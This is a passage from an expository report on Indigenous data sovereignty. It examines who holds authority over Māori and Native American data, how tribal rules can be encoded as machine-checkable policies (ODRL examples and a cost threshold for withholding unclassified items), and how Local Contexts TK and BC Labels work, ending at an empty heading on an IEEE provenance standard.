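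Iwi and hapū are the Māori parties to Te Tiriti. They have no general power to make laws that New Zealand courts will enforce against outsiders, so their authority over data rests mainly on tikanga and any agreements they can negotiate. It also matters which body a developer asks. Many iwi have a trust that manages settlement money, but the trust's mandate over that money does not automatically extend to interviews that one hapū recorded with its elders.

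The Data Iwi Leaders Group works across iwi as part of the National Iwi Chairs Forum, which tribal leaders founded in response to the Foreshore and Seabed Act 2004. *Why counting Māori became so important to iwi* (Te Ao Māori News, 2024) dates the group to 2016 and Te Kāhui Raraunga, the trust that does its work, to 2019. Only 68 per cent of Māori had filled in census forms, and a South Auckland health service lost major funding because of the low count. In May 2024, by agreement with the state's statistics agency, the trust released census data on its own platform, Te Whata, the first time a body outside government had done so. The trust has since published a Māori AI Governance Framework, which it wants agencies to adopt.

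The group is prominent, but its mandate is limited. The National Iwi Chairs Forum describes itself as "never about making decisions for iwi". In the Department of Internal Affairs' *Mana Ōrite Relationship Agreement* (2021), the group and the department accepted that each iwi's primary Treaty relationship is with the Crown, and that their own arrangement was not exclusive and did not replace that relationship. A ministry that consults Te Kāhui Raraunga is consulting a serious national body, but it does not obtain any hapū's consent by doing so.

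The six principles many developers will encounter first come from Te Mana Raraunga, a network of researchers and data practitioners. The network grew out of a workshop in Australia in July 2015 and had more than 100 members by 2020. It is open to iwi data users, technology companies and policymakers who agree with its charter. It advocates for Māori governance of Māori data but does not claim to exercise that governance, so it cannot give companies permission to use the data.

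The AI Forum NZ, an industry association, has a Māori advisory panel. The Forum's *Kāhui Māori Atamai Iahiko* gives the panel's role as to "advise and support our organisation". The Forum lists most members with their iwi, but belonging to an iwi does not make someone its delegate. An individual consultant is not a delegate either, unless a hapū has appointed that person and recorded what for. However, under tikanga a particular person or family may be the kaitiaki of a piece of knowledge, and then their answer counts without an appointment.

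Urban Indigenous organisations have a different kind of claim, based on the people they serve. Since 1963, the Tucson Indian Center in Arizona has offered the city's Native people health care, job training and emergency housing help. Baysa, Lopez and Fred, in *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms*, write that nearly all the data it collected was designed to answer "someone else's questions". The center has a good case for deciding which questions go on its intake forms and who sees the answers, but a poor one for licensing a ceremonial song that a client recorded there, because the song belongs to the client's nation.

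In 2021, the Whānau Ora Commissioning Agency, which delivers family services in New Zealand's North Island under a state contract, asked the Ministry of Health for data on individual Māori who had not been vaccinated against Covid-19. The ministry refused. The High Court set the refusal aside and held that the ministry must use its power to disclose in accordance with Te Tiriti principles, as described in RNZ's *Ministry of Health ordered to reconsider refusal to share Māori vaccine info* (2021). After a second judgment in December, the ministry released data with conditions. The agency won without being an iwi, but the ministry remained the decision-maker throughout, and the agency gained access to the data for one purpose without gaining authority over it.

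The state's claim rests on statutes and possession of the data. It is the weakest claim under Indigenous data principles but usually the most effective in practice. In autumn 2026, the US government's Indian Affairs office consulted tribes on a schedule that would let it destroy their members' adoption files and trust account records after 50 years. Tribes had until 30 November to comment, but Turtle Talk reports that the office had not released the inventories they needed to see which records were affected.

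### A template for a council

Many communities have no body responsible for data. Te Tira Whakamātaki, a Māori environmental organisation, has written a template for creating one, with funding from the Department of Conservation's programme to rid New Zealand of introduced predators by 2050. A community sets up a *Kāhui Rangatira*, a council of respected leaders from the home community, by filling in a *Tuhi Rangi*, or council order. The template, *Tuhi Rangi (Council Order) of the Kāhui Rangatira*, bases the council's authority on the 1835 declaration of independence and cites Te Tiriti and the UN Declaration in support. It does not rely on any New Zealand statute.

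Hakopa's *Reframing Data as a Taonga* explains how the council is meant to work. The council decides what data a project collects, who may use it, and whether outsiders may interpret it at all. It writes the data-sharing agreement itself instead of signing one the researchers bring, and it approves the final reports. Custodians handle individual requests for data, which must be in writing. Before anyone gets data, the custodians must explicitly approve the request, after comparing it with the contributor's original consent and considering how culturally sensitive the material is.

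The template gives less detail about the council itself. It has four lines for signatures, but no clause on how the community chooses its leaders, how long they serve or who can remove them. The council decides by consensus, with mediation or arbitration available for disputes. The custodians may be community members or project staff, and a custodian whose salary comes from the project is in a weak position to refuse the project's requests. Hakopa urges communities to adapt the template, and these are the first gaps to fill if software will rely on the council's decisions.

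If an outside party breaks the agreement, Hakopa suggests that the council send a formal notice with a deadline, such as seven days, and go to court after at most three warnings. The court case would rest on the signed agreement, so the procedure has little force against a company that never signed one. This timetable suits a research team better than an AI agent, which could copy the whole collection in the first hour of a three-week warning period. The sample policies also let the custodians revoke access. With software, they should do that before sending the notice.

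The template also covers cases where one person's consent conflicts with the group's. In Te Tira Whakamātaki's *The Process of the Māori Data Sovereignty Framework*, authority "starts and remains with individual participants", and the council protects it. Contributors can withdraw their data at any time, and the council can refuse a use that a contributor would accept. In effect, an outsider needs both to agree. If a woman wants to publish her genome but her hapū objects, the project cannot publish it. These rules apply only to the project's data, so she could still send a sample to an ancestry company.

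A double consent rule is easy to program and a sensible default for research. It would have failed in the vaccination case. The agency wanted the names to reach people who had not come forward, so it could not have asked each of them for permission first.

### Several nations, or one nation that disagrees

Te Kāhui Raraunga's *Iwi Data & Iwi Information Managers* sets out how the trust avoids choosing between rival claimants on its site, Te Whata. An iwi authority nominates up to two managers, who can tailor only their own iwi's page. If an iwi has more than one authority, the trust asks the authorities to agree on a joint nomination. It leaves disputes between members and authorities to the iwi, and hides the page of any iwi that is absolutely opposed to appearing. The trust says it owns the site but not the data. The drawback is that an iwi whose authorities cannot agree may have no manager.

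A census table can be divided by iwi, but a river survey or a recording of a meeting between two hapū cannot. For data that can't be divided, a cautious system would let each nation use the data for its own purposes and require all of them to agree before anyone else uses it. This gives the most reluctant nation a veto. The nations may prefer a joint committee, but that is for them to arrange, and a developer who proceeds with only some nations' agreement makes the choice for them.

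Authority can also be divided within a nation. The Osage Nation has a separate Minerals Council that controls its oil and gas. After the City of Sand Springs approved a data centre planned for Google on the Osage reservation, the developers sought the council's support. That support would matter on questions about minerals, but it would not show whether the nation as a whole supports the project.

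Many members of Indigenous nations live away from their nation's land. Montana Free Press' *Arrests, frozen bank accounts and a controversial election* (2025) reports that the Northern Cheyenne Tribe has 12,403 enrolled members, of whom 4,618 live on its reservation in Montana. A system that recognised members by a reservation address would miss nearly two-thirds of them. The tribe's rules about its songs or its genetic data should still apply to a member living in Tucson, while the clinic that member uses there sets the rules for its own appointment records. It is harder for members who live away to have a say in the tribe's rules. A special election in October 2025 had no absentee voting, and it also barred women from standing.

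### When the leadership changes

That election came out of a dispute over who governed the Northern Cheyenne. In September 2025 the tribal council voted to remove the president, Gene Small. Traditional chiefs then declared that eight council members had lost their seats and named replacements. The eight kept meeting, so the tribe had two councils. The original members announced that the tribe's bank accounts were frozen. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that deals with tribes, declined to decide between the two councils.

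Turtle Talk's *Tribal Courts in Action* (2026) reports that a tribal judge eventually ruled that the chiefs' declaration was void and that the special election could not create a lawful council. The judge accepted that custom still matters culturally and politically, but held that it cannot override the constitution's procedure for removing officials. Other nations may rank custom and their constitutions differently, so a developer cannot assume that either the elected body or the traditional one always prevails.

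Suppose the replacement council had let an AI company train a model on the tribe's health records in November 2025. By the judge's reasoning, that council never had the power to agree, so the permission was probably void from the start. A system could block further access as soon as the ruling came out, but the company would already have its model. While leadership is in dispute, a system should refuse new releases to outsiders but keep records open to the clinic that holds them, which needs them whoever is president. The bank freeze shows how much a total stop can hurt people. Several of the original council members told Montana Free Press that they had gone unpaid.

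In January 2026, members of the Eastern Shoshone in Wyoming had a different dispute, about whether a meeting of their General Council and its vote had been legitimate (Wyoming Public Media, 2026). Every enrolled adult can vote at General Council meetings, which have a quorum of 75. The elected business council briefly closed the tribal offices and said they would stay shut until a tribal court resolved the matter. A program that checked only whether the General Council had passed a resolution would have missed the dispute.

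### Different answers on data centres

On 6 October 2026 the Northern Cheyenne council unanimously banned data centres on tribal land, reviving a proposal that had stalled when the council was ousted (Buffalo's Fire, *Data center developments banned by Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council*, 2026). The ban covers "server farms", "cloud campuses" and anything similar under another name. Rickert (2026), in *Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe Opposes Hyperscale Data Center Development Near Akwesasne*, reported another tribal council's opposition the same month. But Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026) lists tribes that have taken the opposite position. The Cherokee Nation defines a "hyperscale" centre as one larger than 10,000 square feet that needs more than 100 megawatts.

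| Nation | Position |
|---|---|
| Northern Cheyenne | Bans all data centre development on tribal land |
| Cherokee Nation | Bans hyperscale centres on tribally owned and trust land |
| Seminole Nation of Oklahoma | Moratorium on generative-AI and hyperscale centres; no talks about a centre of any size while it lasts |
| Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians | Supports a temporary Michigan moratorium until the state has a process for consulting tribes |
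| Colusa Indian Community | Has a partnership to develop an AI and energy campus on its land |
| Forest County Potawatomi | Has owned a commercial data centre in Milwaukee since 2013 |
| Hoopa Valley Tribe | Opened its own centre in July 2026 to run its broadband network |

Some of these positions are compatible, since Hoopa's centre is not hyperscale, but the Seminole and Colusa positions conflict. The decisions are mainly about matters other than data, such as the water and electricity bills that the Northern Cheyenne council cited. Still, governments with similar legal powers gave opposite answers to similar requests. A developer who encoded a single Indigenous position on data centres would therefore override either the Colusa community's decision in favour or the Seminole Nation's decision against.

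The Cherokee case also shows how much detail a correct entry needs. The ban does not cover the whole reservation, which includes land the tribe does not own and a long-established Google centre at Pryor. The Nation will not consider supporting new projects on land it does not own without robust consultation, according to Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation issues Data Center Task Force report, new policy actions*. An entry that read "Cherokee reservation: banned" would therefore be wrong, as would any entry written before the Nation announced the ban in August 2026.

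Cherokee citizens do not all agree, either. Of the 1,593 who answered a survey, 64 per cent opposed hyperscale construction on the reservation, 14 per cent supported it and 22 per cent were unsure, according to Tribal Business News. The government's decision is the rule, and an AI agent should apply it even when the user is a citizen who supports construction, but the agent should not present the rule as the view of all Cherokee people.

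### What a system must store about authority

A system therefore needs to record where each rule came from. The entries below are invented examples for the hapū whose elders' interviews are in a university archive.

| What to store | Example |
|---|---|
| Who decided | The hapū's data council |
| Source of its mandate | Resolution of a hapū meeting, 14 March 2026 |
| Data covered | 62 interviews, with all copies and transcripts |
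| Decision | Language teaching for members allowed; commercial use refused |
| Valid until | 14 March 2028, then closed to outsiders until the council renews it |
| Who can revoke | The council or a hapū meeting; each speaker, for their own interview |
| Other claimants | A neighbouring hapū, for three interviews |
| During a dispute | No new release to outsiders; members keep their access |

The record names a body rather than a person because leaders change. It has an expiry date so that somebody has to ask again, much as the 2021 agreement with the Department of Internal Affairs provides for a review every three years. The system should keep old entries instead of overwriting them, because a court may later rule that a council had no power when it made a decision. Advice should be stored separately so that programs do not process it as permission.

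However, a developer will usually fill in the first row and will be tempted to name whoever is likely to agree. Governments have done something similar. Native News' *Forces of Change* describes an earlier dispute in which the Bureau of Indian Affairs first recognised a tribal president named Killsback, then refused to do further business with him after receiving a legal opinion from the council's lawyer. Killsback thought his removal was illegal but left office, partly because the bureau ran the reservation's police. An AI company has no police, but it can offer money and a contract. The council order does not remove the risk, because in Hakopa's account an outsider often starts the project and the community forms its council afterwards.

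One option is that the nation should make the nomination, as iwi do for Te Whata. This helps a great deal, but somebody still has to decide which groups may nominate. Te Whata relies on an official statistical classification of iwi, so a group missing from it has no page. Another option is to publish the record and pause when a plausible claimant objects. Obstructive people could use this to cause delay, but a delay is easier to repair than a release of data.

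The most persuasive reply is that developers already choose whom to listen to and seldom have to write it down. If they record a named body and its mandate, a rival can challenge the choice. Someone other than the developer must judge that challenge. The Northern Cheyenne have a court for this, and a hapū without one could name a mediator in the record before any dispute begins.

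## Turning a principle into a rule that software can check

Even when a developer knows who the authority holder is, that body may state its decisions as principles. A person can act on "uphold the dignity of our people", but a program needs a fact it can compare with something. Turning the principle into a rule the program can check takes several steps, and each involves a choice that the authority holder should make or approve.

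### From principle to action

*Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023), Te Kāhui Raraunga's guidance for the New Zealand public service, covers Māori data that agencies hold and technology they buy, such as facial recognition. At a minimum, according to the guidance, agencies should not share data that people supplied on the explicit understanding that it would stay where it was. A developer could translate that into the following rule.

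| Step | Question it answers | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | What matters? | Free, prior and informed consent |
| Duty | Who must do what? | An agency that promised not to share data must not share it |
| Condition | When does the duty apply? | When another organisation asks for the data, or someone merges it with another dataset |
| Test | Which recorded fact decides the matter? | Whether the record has a "do not share" flag |
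| Action | What does the software do? | Flag present: refuse. Flag allows sharing: release. No flag: refer to a person |

The flags are the authors' own suggestion. They want the flags to be public, so that people can monitor how agencies use their data, and want each part of a merged dataset to keep its own flag.

The duty in the table is already narrower than the principle. It protects people who received a promise, but not those who were never asked. An agency that wants few restrictions will choose the narrowest duty it can defend, so the authority holder needs to approve the choice of duty as well as the finished rule.

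A software check can only use recorded facts. When a principle calls for judgment, the usual solution is for a person to make the judgment and for the software to check that they did. For example, a program cannot determine whether an algorithm upholds dignity, but it can block any version that the hapū's data council has not approved. This check only establishes that an approval exists, and the record is the same whether the council considered the question for five minutes or a month.

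### What the eight pillars ask of an algorithm

Kukutai and colleagues divide their guidance into eight *pou*, or pillars. They say it cannot prescribe a step-by-step method for every agency, so the tests in the last column below illustrate how a developer might continue.

| Pillar | What it asks | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and workforce | Staff recognise and stop analysis that blames Māori or treats them as deficient | Has a trained reviewer approved the analysis? |
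| Infrastructure | Māori share decisions about systems, and data stays close to where people use it | Does the query run where the data is, without making a central copy? |
| Collection | Agencies collect only what they need, with the support of at least one Māori collective that has rights in the data | Does every field have a purpose, and is the collective's support on file? |
| Protection | Privacy covers groups as well as individuals, and storage is in New Zealand where practicable | Where is the server? Could the output identify a small hapū? |
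| Access, sharing and repatriation | Rights-holders must agree before data becomes open, and unused data goes back to them | Is there a permission on file? Has the return date passed? |
| Use and reuse | People can find out whether their data trains an algorithm, and can challenge it | Is the algorithm on a public register? |
| Quality and integrity | Agencies monitor data quality for Māori, record harms and accept sanctions | Is the error rate higher for Māori than for others? |
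| Classification | Māori define what counts as Māori data and how sensitive it is | Did a Māori authority assign this record's class? |

Some of these tests can pass when the agency has not met its duty. US law allows federal authorities to compel American companies to hand over data stored abroad, so a check on the server's location would pass data that a foreign government can still obtain. Officials can also fill in a purpose field without giving a clear reason. In 2016 the Ministry of Social Development started requiring community organisations to hand over data on individual clients, including people who had sought help with family violence. The Privacy Commissioner found that the ministry had not clearly explained why it needed the data, and the ministry stopped. A mandatory purpose field might have exposed the problem earlier, or an official might have met the requirement by entering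 "service improvement".

Software can also fail to identify a dataset as Māori data. In 2010 the same ministry analysed the later prison costs of young people who had been in contact with child protection and youth justice. Its models had no ethnic identifier, but Māori are so over-represented in the justice system that much of the analysis was about them. A program that checked for an ethnicity column would not have applied the rules for Māori data.

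### Principles written for algorithms

*Māori algorithmic sovereignty* (Brown, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) extends the six Māori data sovereignty principles to any algorithm that uses Māori data, or that someone uses to make decisions about Māori or about environments in which Māori have rights. A credit-scoring model trained only on data about Australians therefore comes under the principles once a bank applies it to Māori customers. "Algorithm" here means the whole decision-making process, including the motives for building it and the people who interpret its results.

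Much of the content carries over from the data principles, but each principle now requires more. Rangatiratanga extends Māori control to an algorithm's motives, design and maintenance. Under whakapapa, developers must disclose, before anyone applies the algorithm, who is involved and why they are building it. They must also account for the environmental impact. Brown and colleagues added a right of redress to whanaungatanga so that Māori can challenge a result. Kotahitanga requires Māori involvement in every part of the process. Manaakitanga requires consent from any Māori community the algorithm is applied to, even if none of that community's data went into the algorithm. Under kaitiakitanga, Māori decide whether outputs, as well as inputs, are tapu (restricted) or noa (open).

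Covering outputs is important for AI agents because an agent's summary of a restricted interview is a new document without a class of its own. The safest rule is that an output takes the strictest class of any of its inputs until someone with authority reclassifies it.

Applying the consent principle strictly would stop some programmes that many people would want to keep. New Zealand's Equity Index, which replaced an older formula for school funding, measures the average disadvantage of each school's students using 27 variables, including parental history and contact with the justice and welfare systems. The students never opted in, and Kukutai and colleagues criticise the government for assuming that it had public approval. A strict consent test would block every input, halting a formula meant to direct money to disadvantaged students. Kukutai and colleagues allow departures from consent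 if the justification is explicit and Māori take part in the decision, so referring this case to a panel with Māori members is probably better than blocking it.

Brown and colleagues earlier tried a more fixed framework for assessing algorithms, which worked well for some algorithms but was much harder to use for others. They now recommend deriving new questions for each component of each algorithm. A question about inputs might be what control Māori have over which data is closed, and one about motives might be whether Māori can change the algorithm's purpose. This is more work than using a checklist, and it means that a developer cannot reuse one system's tests for another.

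### Sorting data by sensitivity

Writing a separate rule for every recording in a large archive is impractical, so institutions sort records into classes and attach rules to each class. A common scheme grades records by openness, as public, internal, confidential or restricted. Kukutai and colleagues also consider other dimensions, such as whether data has special significance for a particular iwi or hapū, whether it needs special protection, whether it could make money, and how much harm its misuse could cause. A plant remedy might be both widely known and commercially valuable, so separate fields are better than a single grade, which would miss one of the two.

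They also warn against treating data as "more" or "less" Māori, and say an agency should not exempt a dataset because the Māori share of it falls below some percentage. They warn against treating the boundaries between categories as sharp, too, which is difficult in software because each record has to go in some category. Including "undecided" as a category with its own rule partly solves this.

Tapu and noa can serve as classes, but tapu does not mean secret. Whakapapa (genealogy) is widely regarded as tapu, and Kukutai and colleagues complain that whānau (families) struggle to access their own because it is scattered across archives, land courts and foreign websites. A developer who mapped tapu onto "top secret" would make access even harder. The class should instead trigger a check of who is asking and under what conditions.

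A *rāhui* is a prohibition, such as a ban on fishing in a bay. Kukutai and colleagues apply the word to data: if an agency has acted in bad faith, Māori could have the data moved to a "vault" for a period to prevent further misuse. Software can best treat a rāhui as a temporary hold that overrides a record's class. A noa recording is closed while under rāhui, and is treated as noa again when the people who imposed the rāhui lift it.

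Sensitivity can also vary within a file. *Tribal Data Sovereignty Literature Review* (Diaz, 2026) recommends separating sensitive fields, such as ceremonial knowledge and site locations, from the rest. A river survey could then be open except for the column showing where graves are. Rejoining the columns, or matching the survey with an old map, would restore the risk, so the rule also has to cover combinations of files.

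### Permissions, prohibitions and duties

Once a community has decided on its rules, a developer needs to write them in a format that different programs can read. One candidate is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), which Kukutai and colleagues suggest in a footnote. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, defines ODRL's structure in *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018).

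An ODRL policy is a group of rules about an asset, which can be a recording, a dataset or a whole collection. Each rule names an action, and can name the party that issues the rule and the party that receives it. There are three kinds of rule:

- A permission allows an action.
- A prohibition disallows one. It can include remedies that a party must carry out after breaking it.
- A duty obliges a party to do something, such as pay a fee. Attached to a permission, it is a precondition. A hapū could require a researcher to send it a copy of the research plan before opening a file.

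A rule can also have constraints. Each constraint compares two values, as in "number of uses is less than 10". A permission applies only if all its constraints are satisfied and all its duties are fulfilled.

Actions form a hierarchy. "Play" falls under "use", so a prohibition on use also prohibits playing. This matters with AI because a developer can't list in advance everything an agent might do with a file. A rule against copying might not cover summarising, but a rule against use covers both if the vocabulary places summarising under use.

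The standard ODRL vocabulary has no terms for clan membership or a storytelling season, but a community can add them by publishing an extension called an ODRL profile. The W3C ODRL Community Group notes that any program that processes policies with a profile must be able to interpret it. If an AI company's software has never loaded the tribe's profile, it cannot evaluate the tribe's rules and should reject the data rather than skip the terms it doesn't recognise.

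A developer might also mistake a published policy for a licence. The default policy type is a "Set", which grants no privileges to anyone, according to W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2*. An "Offer" grants none either, but an "Agreement", which names both the giver and the receiver, grants what it describes.

### An archive with three rules

Suppose that a tribe has an archive with 40 recordings of stories that people tell only in winter. The tribe, the archive and the rules are invented. The tribe's culture committee is the authority holder, and it has made three rules:

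- Season: nobody tells the stories outside the winter season, which the committee opens and closes.
- Kinship: each story belongs to a clan, and members of that clan may hear it.
- Purpose: family use and teaching are fine, and commercial use is forbidden.

In the tribe's profile, the action "tell" includes playing a recording, showing its transcript and summarising the story. Training an AI model falls under the broader action "use". Simplified from ODRL's own notation, the policy looks like this:

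```
PERMISSION
  action:      tell
  receiver:    members of the story's clan
  constraint:  season = open
  constraint:  purpose is family or teaching

PROHIBITION
  action:      tell
  constraint:  season = closed

PROHIBITION
  action:      use
  constraint:  purpose = commercial
```

The archive's software refuses a request if any prohibition applies. If only the permission applies, it allows the request. If nothing applies, it refers the request to the committee.

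| Request | What applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In January, a clan member wants to play her grandmother's story to her children | The permission | Allow |
| In July, the same woman asks an AI agent to summarise the story for a lesson | The season prohibition | Refuse until the season opens |
| In January, a games company wants the recordings to train a voice model | The commercial prohibition | Refuse |
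| In January, a man whom the clan has adopted wants to hear a story with his children, but he is not on its membership list | Nothing | Refer to the committee |

The policy includes the season in both the prohibition and the permission in case the committee's server is down and the software cannot find out whether the season is open. If only the prohibition included it, a missing value would leave its constraint unsatisfied, so the prohibition would not apply and the software would play a winter story in July. Because the permission also requires an open season, neither rule applies when the value is missing, and the request goes to the committee.

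The kinship test checks a list that the clan has to keep up to date. The purpose test is weaker because it checks only what the requester says. An employee of the games company who belongs to the clan could type "family" as her purpose. The software would accept this, but the tribe would have a record of a false statement to use against the company.

Purposes can also overlap. A clan member who charges for a language class is both teaching and trading, so the permission and a prohibition both apply. This archive's software gives priority to the prohibition, which may not be what the committee wanted. The committee should decide which takes priority before the class starts.

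### A default for unclassified items

The example assumed that someone had classified the recordings, but often nobody has. Kukutai and colleagues cite a survey in which only 39 per cent of 214 public bodies had identified which of their information was important to Māori. Software that handles unclassified information needs a default rule.

Let p be the probability that an unclassified item is one that the community would restrict. Releasing the item does harm only if it should have been restricted, so the expected cost of release is p × the cost of a wrongful release. Withholding it does harm only if it should have been open, so the expected cost of withholding is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrongful refusal. The software should withhold when

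p × cost of wrongful release > (1 − p) × cost of wrongful refusal.

To minimise expected harm, the software withholds an item when the probability that it should be restricted is greater than the harm of a wrongful refusal divided by the sum of the harms of a wrongful refusal and a wrongful release. If a wrongful release is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Suppose there are 1,000 unclassified recordings, of which 30 should be restricted. Counting each wrongful refusal as one unit of harm, releasing them all does 30 × 50 = 1,500 units of harm, while withholding them all does 970. If only 10 should be restricted, releasing them all is better, because it does 500 units of harm and withholding them all does 990.

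Treating a wrongful release as much more harmful than a wrongful refusal is reasonable for outside requests, because a refusal can be reversed later and a release usually can't. But if a tribe's own clinic needs vaccination records during an epidemic, refusing might be as harmful as a leak, in which case the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Rainfall tables are also much less likely to be restricted than recordings of ceremonies. The default should therefore depend on the requester and the type of data. A single setting for the whole archive would bring back blanket refusal, which is a failure under the CARE principles.

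Asking a person often has a lower expected loss than either default. Suppose that a review counts as a loss of half a unit and the reviewer is always right. With the original losses of 50 and 1, review is best whenever p is between 1 and 50 per cent. In practice this range is too wide, because reviewers make mistakes and have other work, but software should probably still refer far more items to a person than it decides itself.

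Whoever decides how much harm each mistake does can shift the threshold in their own favour, even if the arithmetic is correct. A company that wants the data could say that a wrongful release is only four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which would raise the threshold to 20 per cent. The authority holder should set both numbers, including the harm of refusal, because its own members bear much of that harm when a school or clinic cannot get data.

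A deeper objection is that the harm of exposing sacred material can't be weighed against other benefits. Assigning that harm any finite value implies that enough small conveniences would justify exposing a ceremony, and many people would reject that whatever the number. An infinite value would reduce the threshold for withholding to zero, so the software would withhold everything that had any chance of being sacred, even rainfall tables. A community could exempt named categories from the calculation and keep them closed until a person opens them. That works for items already known to be sacred, but not for unclassified items, because nobody knows which category they belong to.

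The objection is right about what the formula cannot measure, but the formula can still expose the assumptions behind a developer's default. If one item in ten should be restricted, a policy of "publish unless flagged" makes sense only if a wrongful release is less than nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A developer who uses that default has already judged how the two harms compare, probably without asking anyone, and a community can reject that judgment without proposing another.

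### What resists translation

Some obligations depend on a relationship that continues after the data changes hands. Kukutai and colleagues compare access to data with a *pōwhiri*, a welcome ceremony in which visitors and hosts first establish good relations, and they treat consent as something the parties keep negotiating. Software can handle part of this. It can request fresh consent when a child whose parents consented for her comes of age or, when a speaker dies, close the file until the family has decided what to do. It cannot detect that a researcher has stopped visiting, or that the hapū no longer trusts him, unless somebody records it.

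Other rules are themselves restricted knowledge. The *Māori Data Governance Model* names Hine-Raraunga as the source of its vision but omits the figure's story, explaining in a footnote that it is "not appropriate to include in a report for wide distribution". Similarly, if a community published a rule that admitted only people who had taken part in a particular ceremony, it would reveal that the ceremony exists. The community could instead run the test on its own server and return only "yes" or "no". This hides the reason for each answer, but someone who sent hundreds of requests could infer a good deal from the pattern of answers. The server would therefore need to limit requests and use the same brief wording for every refusal.

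Withholding a rule is compatible with the transparency that Brown and colleagues ask for, because their principle is about algorithms that others apply to Māori. It requires developers to explain those algorithms, but it does not require Māori to explain their tikanga to developers.

Tikanga also changes, and a written rule can lag behind it. Elders might decide at a funeral that a recording may be played that evening, when nobody is available to edit the policy. An expiry date would force a review, but not in time for that evening. Over time, people could also come to treat the software's version as the real rule because it controls access to the file. Brown and colleagues prefer a "living framework" for assessing algorithms, and a community's own rules need to be at least as flexible. In practice, this means a named person can override the software immediately and update the policy afterwards.

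The usual answer to these difficulties is to have the software refer hard cases to a person, as the archive did with the adopted father. This works for cases that the software can recognise as hard. But referrals add to the work of Māori data experts, who are already overstretched, and if a referral waits for months, the request has in practice been refused.

Automated checks do not help when a harmful request looks routine. New Zealand's 1991 census asked about iwi affiliation for the first time in nearly a century. In 1996, a researcher named Gould used the results to rank the 16 largest iwi by social and economic indicators, and speculated that the top-ranked one had done well because of its long contact with Europeans. The data was aggregated and the purpose was research, so most of the tests in this section would have allowed his analysis. A community could now add a rule that refers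 any ranking of iwi to a person, but it would know to do so only because such a ranking had already been published.

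## Labels and provenance records that travel with data

The invented archive of winter stories can apply its rules only to requests that reach its server, so it cannot apply them when a researcher passes a downloaded recording to a colleague. The colleague will learn the tribe's conditions only if the file comes with them or a way to find them.

### Labels, Notices and the Hub

In March 1890 an amateur anthropologist, Jesse Walter Fewkes, recorded Passamaquoddy people from Maine on wax cylinders. The cylinders went to a museum at Harvard, disappeared, turned up again in the 1970s and moved to the Library of Congress. *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the catalogue kept Fewkes's name but included little about what was on the recordings. The tribe received cassette copies in the early 1980s, but the sound was too poor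 to follow. In 2014 new technology let the Library recover more of the sound, which also gave it a chance to correct the catalogue with the tribe.

Copyright in a recording usually went to the person who made it, so many communities cannot license recordings of their own elders, and a better catalogue entry does not change who owns them. Local Contexts, a nonprofit co-founded by the New York University researcher Jane Anderson, offers communities a tool that does not depend on copyright.

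Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels are for cultural material, and Biocultural (BC) Labels are mainly for samples, genetic data and environmental data. Local Contexts supplies an icon and template wording for each Label, and the community rewrites the wording to fit its own rules.

| Label | What the community tells users |
|---|---|
| TK Attribution | Earlier records left out or misnamed the people behind this material. Use the correct names from now on. |
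| TK Non-Commercial | You may use this for purposes such as study, but not commercially. |
| TK Outreach | This is for education and outreach. |
| TK Seasonal | People usually hear or use this at a particular time of year. |
| TK Community Use Only | This is not usually public, and the community has its own conditions for circulating it. |
| BC Provenance | We have an interest in this sample or dataset because of where it came from. |
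| BC Consent Verified | Conditions of consent apply to the use of this data. |

A 2023 film about the Penobscot Nation, *They Returned Home*, carries the first three.

Only communities apply Labels. A museum, library or researcher holding the material can instead apply a Notice, which DataCite's *Local Contexts Notices and Labels* describes as a placeholder. Institutions cannot change the wording of the TK Notice. According to Local Contexts' *TK Notice*, this Notice means that the material has "accompanying cultural rights and responsibilities" that need attention before anyone shares or uses it. It may also mean that the community is still negotiating its Labels. Another Notice, Open to Collaborate, commits an institution to working with Indigenous peoples on its collections.

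Institutions create Notices and communities create Labels on the Local Contexts Hub, a website. When a university registers a collection and generates a TK Notice, the Hub notifies the community concerned, which can then add Labels. Catalogues receive Notices and Labels through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data. The University of Maine's environmental DNA programme uses the Open to Collaborate Notice. Tribal historic preservation officers in the state hear about samples from their tribes' lands and can label them.

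According to Mukurtu's *Understanding Legacy Traditional Knowledge Labels*, a community can edit a Label in the Hub and the change reaches all the content that uses it, so the community doesn't have to write to every archive. Labels that communities made in an older version of the Mukurtu software still appear, but nobody can edit them, so a site may keep displaying a rule that the community has since dropped.

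A Notice can also stay in place for years. It requires little of the institution, which does not have to finish talks with the community or even start them. Anderson and colleagues set out five areas of action for institutions: acknowledgment, attribution, authorship, access and authority. They treat a Notice as an initial step towards attribution. An AI developer who finds a Notice should ask before using the data, and should not assume that anyone has already done so.

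### The legal force of a Label

Local Contexts describes Labels and Notices as "extra-legal mechanisms", meaning that they work outside existing legislation, so ignoring a Label is not by itself a breach of any law. *TK labels & CC licenses* (Myers, 2026) quotes this description from the organisation's FAQ.

The contrast with Creative Commons licences is clearest for the non-commercial TK Label, which looks much like the Creative Commons non-commercial licence. Only a copyright holder can grant that licence, and the holder can sue anyone who breaks its terms. A community can apply the Label to a recording it does not own, such as an 1890 cylinder, because applying the Label does not involve claiming a legal right over it. For the same reason, the Label gives the community no grounds to sue if a company sells the recording.

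Local Contexts once offered both TK Labels and TK Licences. *A Platform for TK Licenses and Labels* describes the Licences as additional legal agreements "for when you own the content". Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence is also a legal agreement. Under Local Contexts' *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Agreement*, communities keep the copyright in their own Label text, so a people may own the text of a Label on a recording that somebody else owns.

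A Label can gain legal effect through another document. For example, if a university's access agreement requires users to follow the Labels, a user who ignores one breaks the agreement. A Label might also help prove in court that a company knew of a community's objection.

A label's wording can be mild even when the restriction is serious. The template for Local Contexts' *TK Community Use Only* states that the material "is not, and never was, free, public, or available", then asks users to think about how they will use it and to respect different cultural expectations. A conscientious person would probably stop and contact the community. For an AI agent to do the same, somebody has to translate "think about" into an action, such as referring the request to the community.

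### The IEEE standard on provenance

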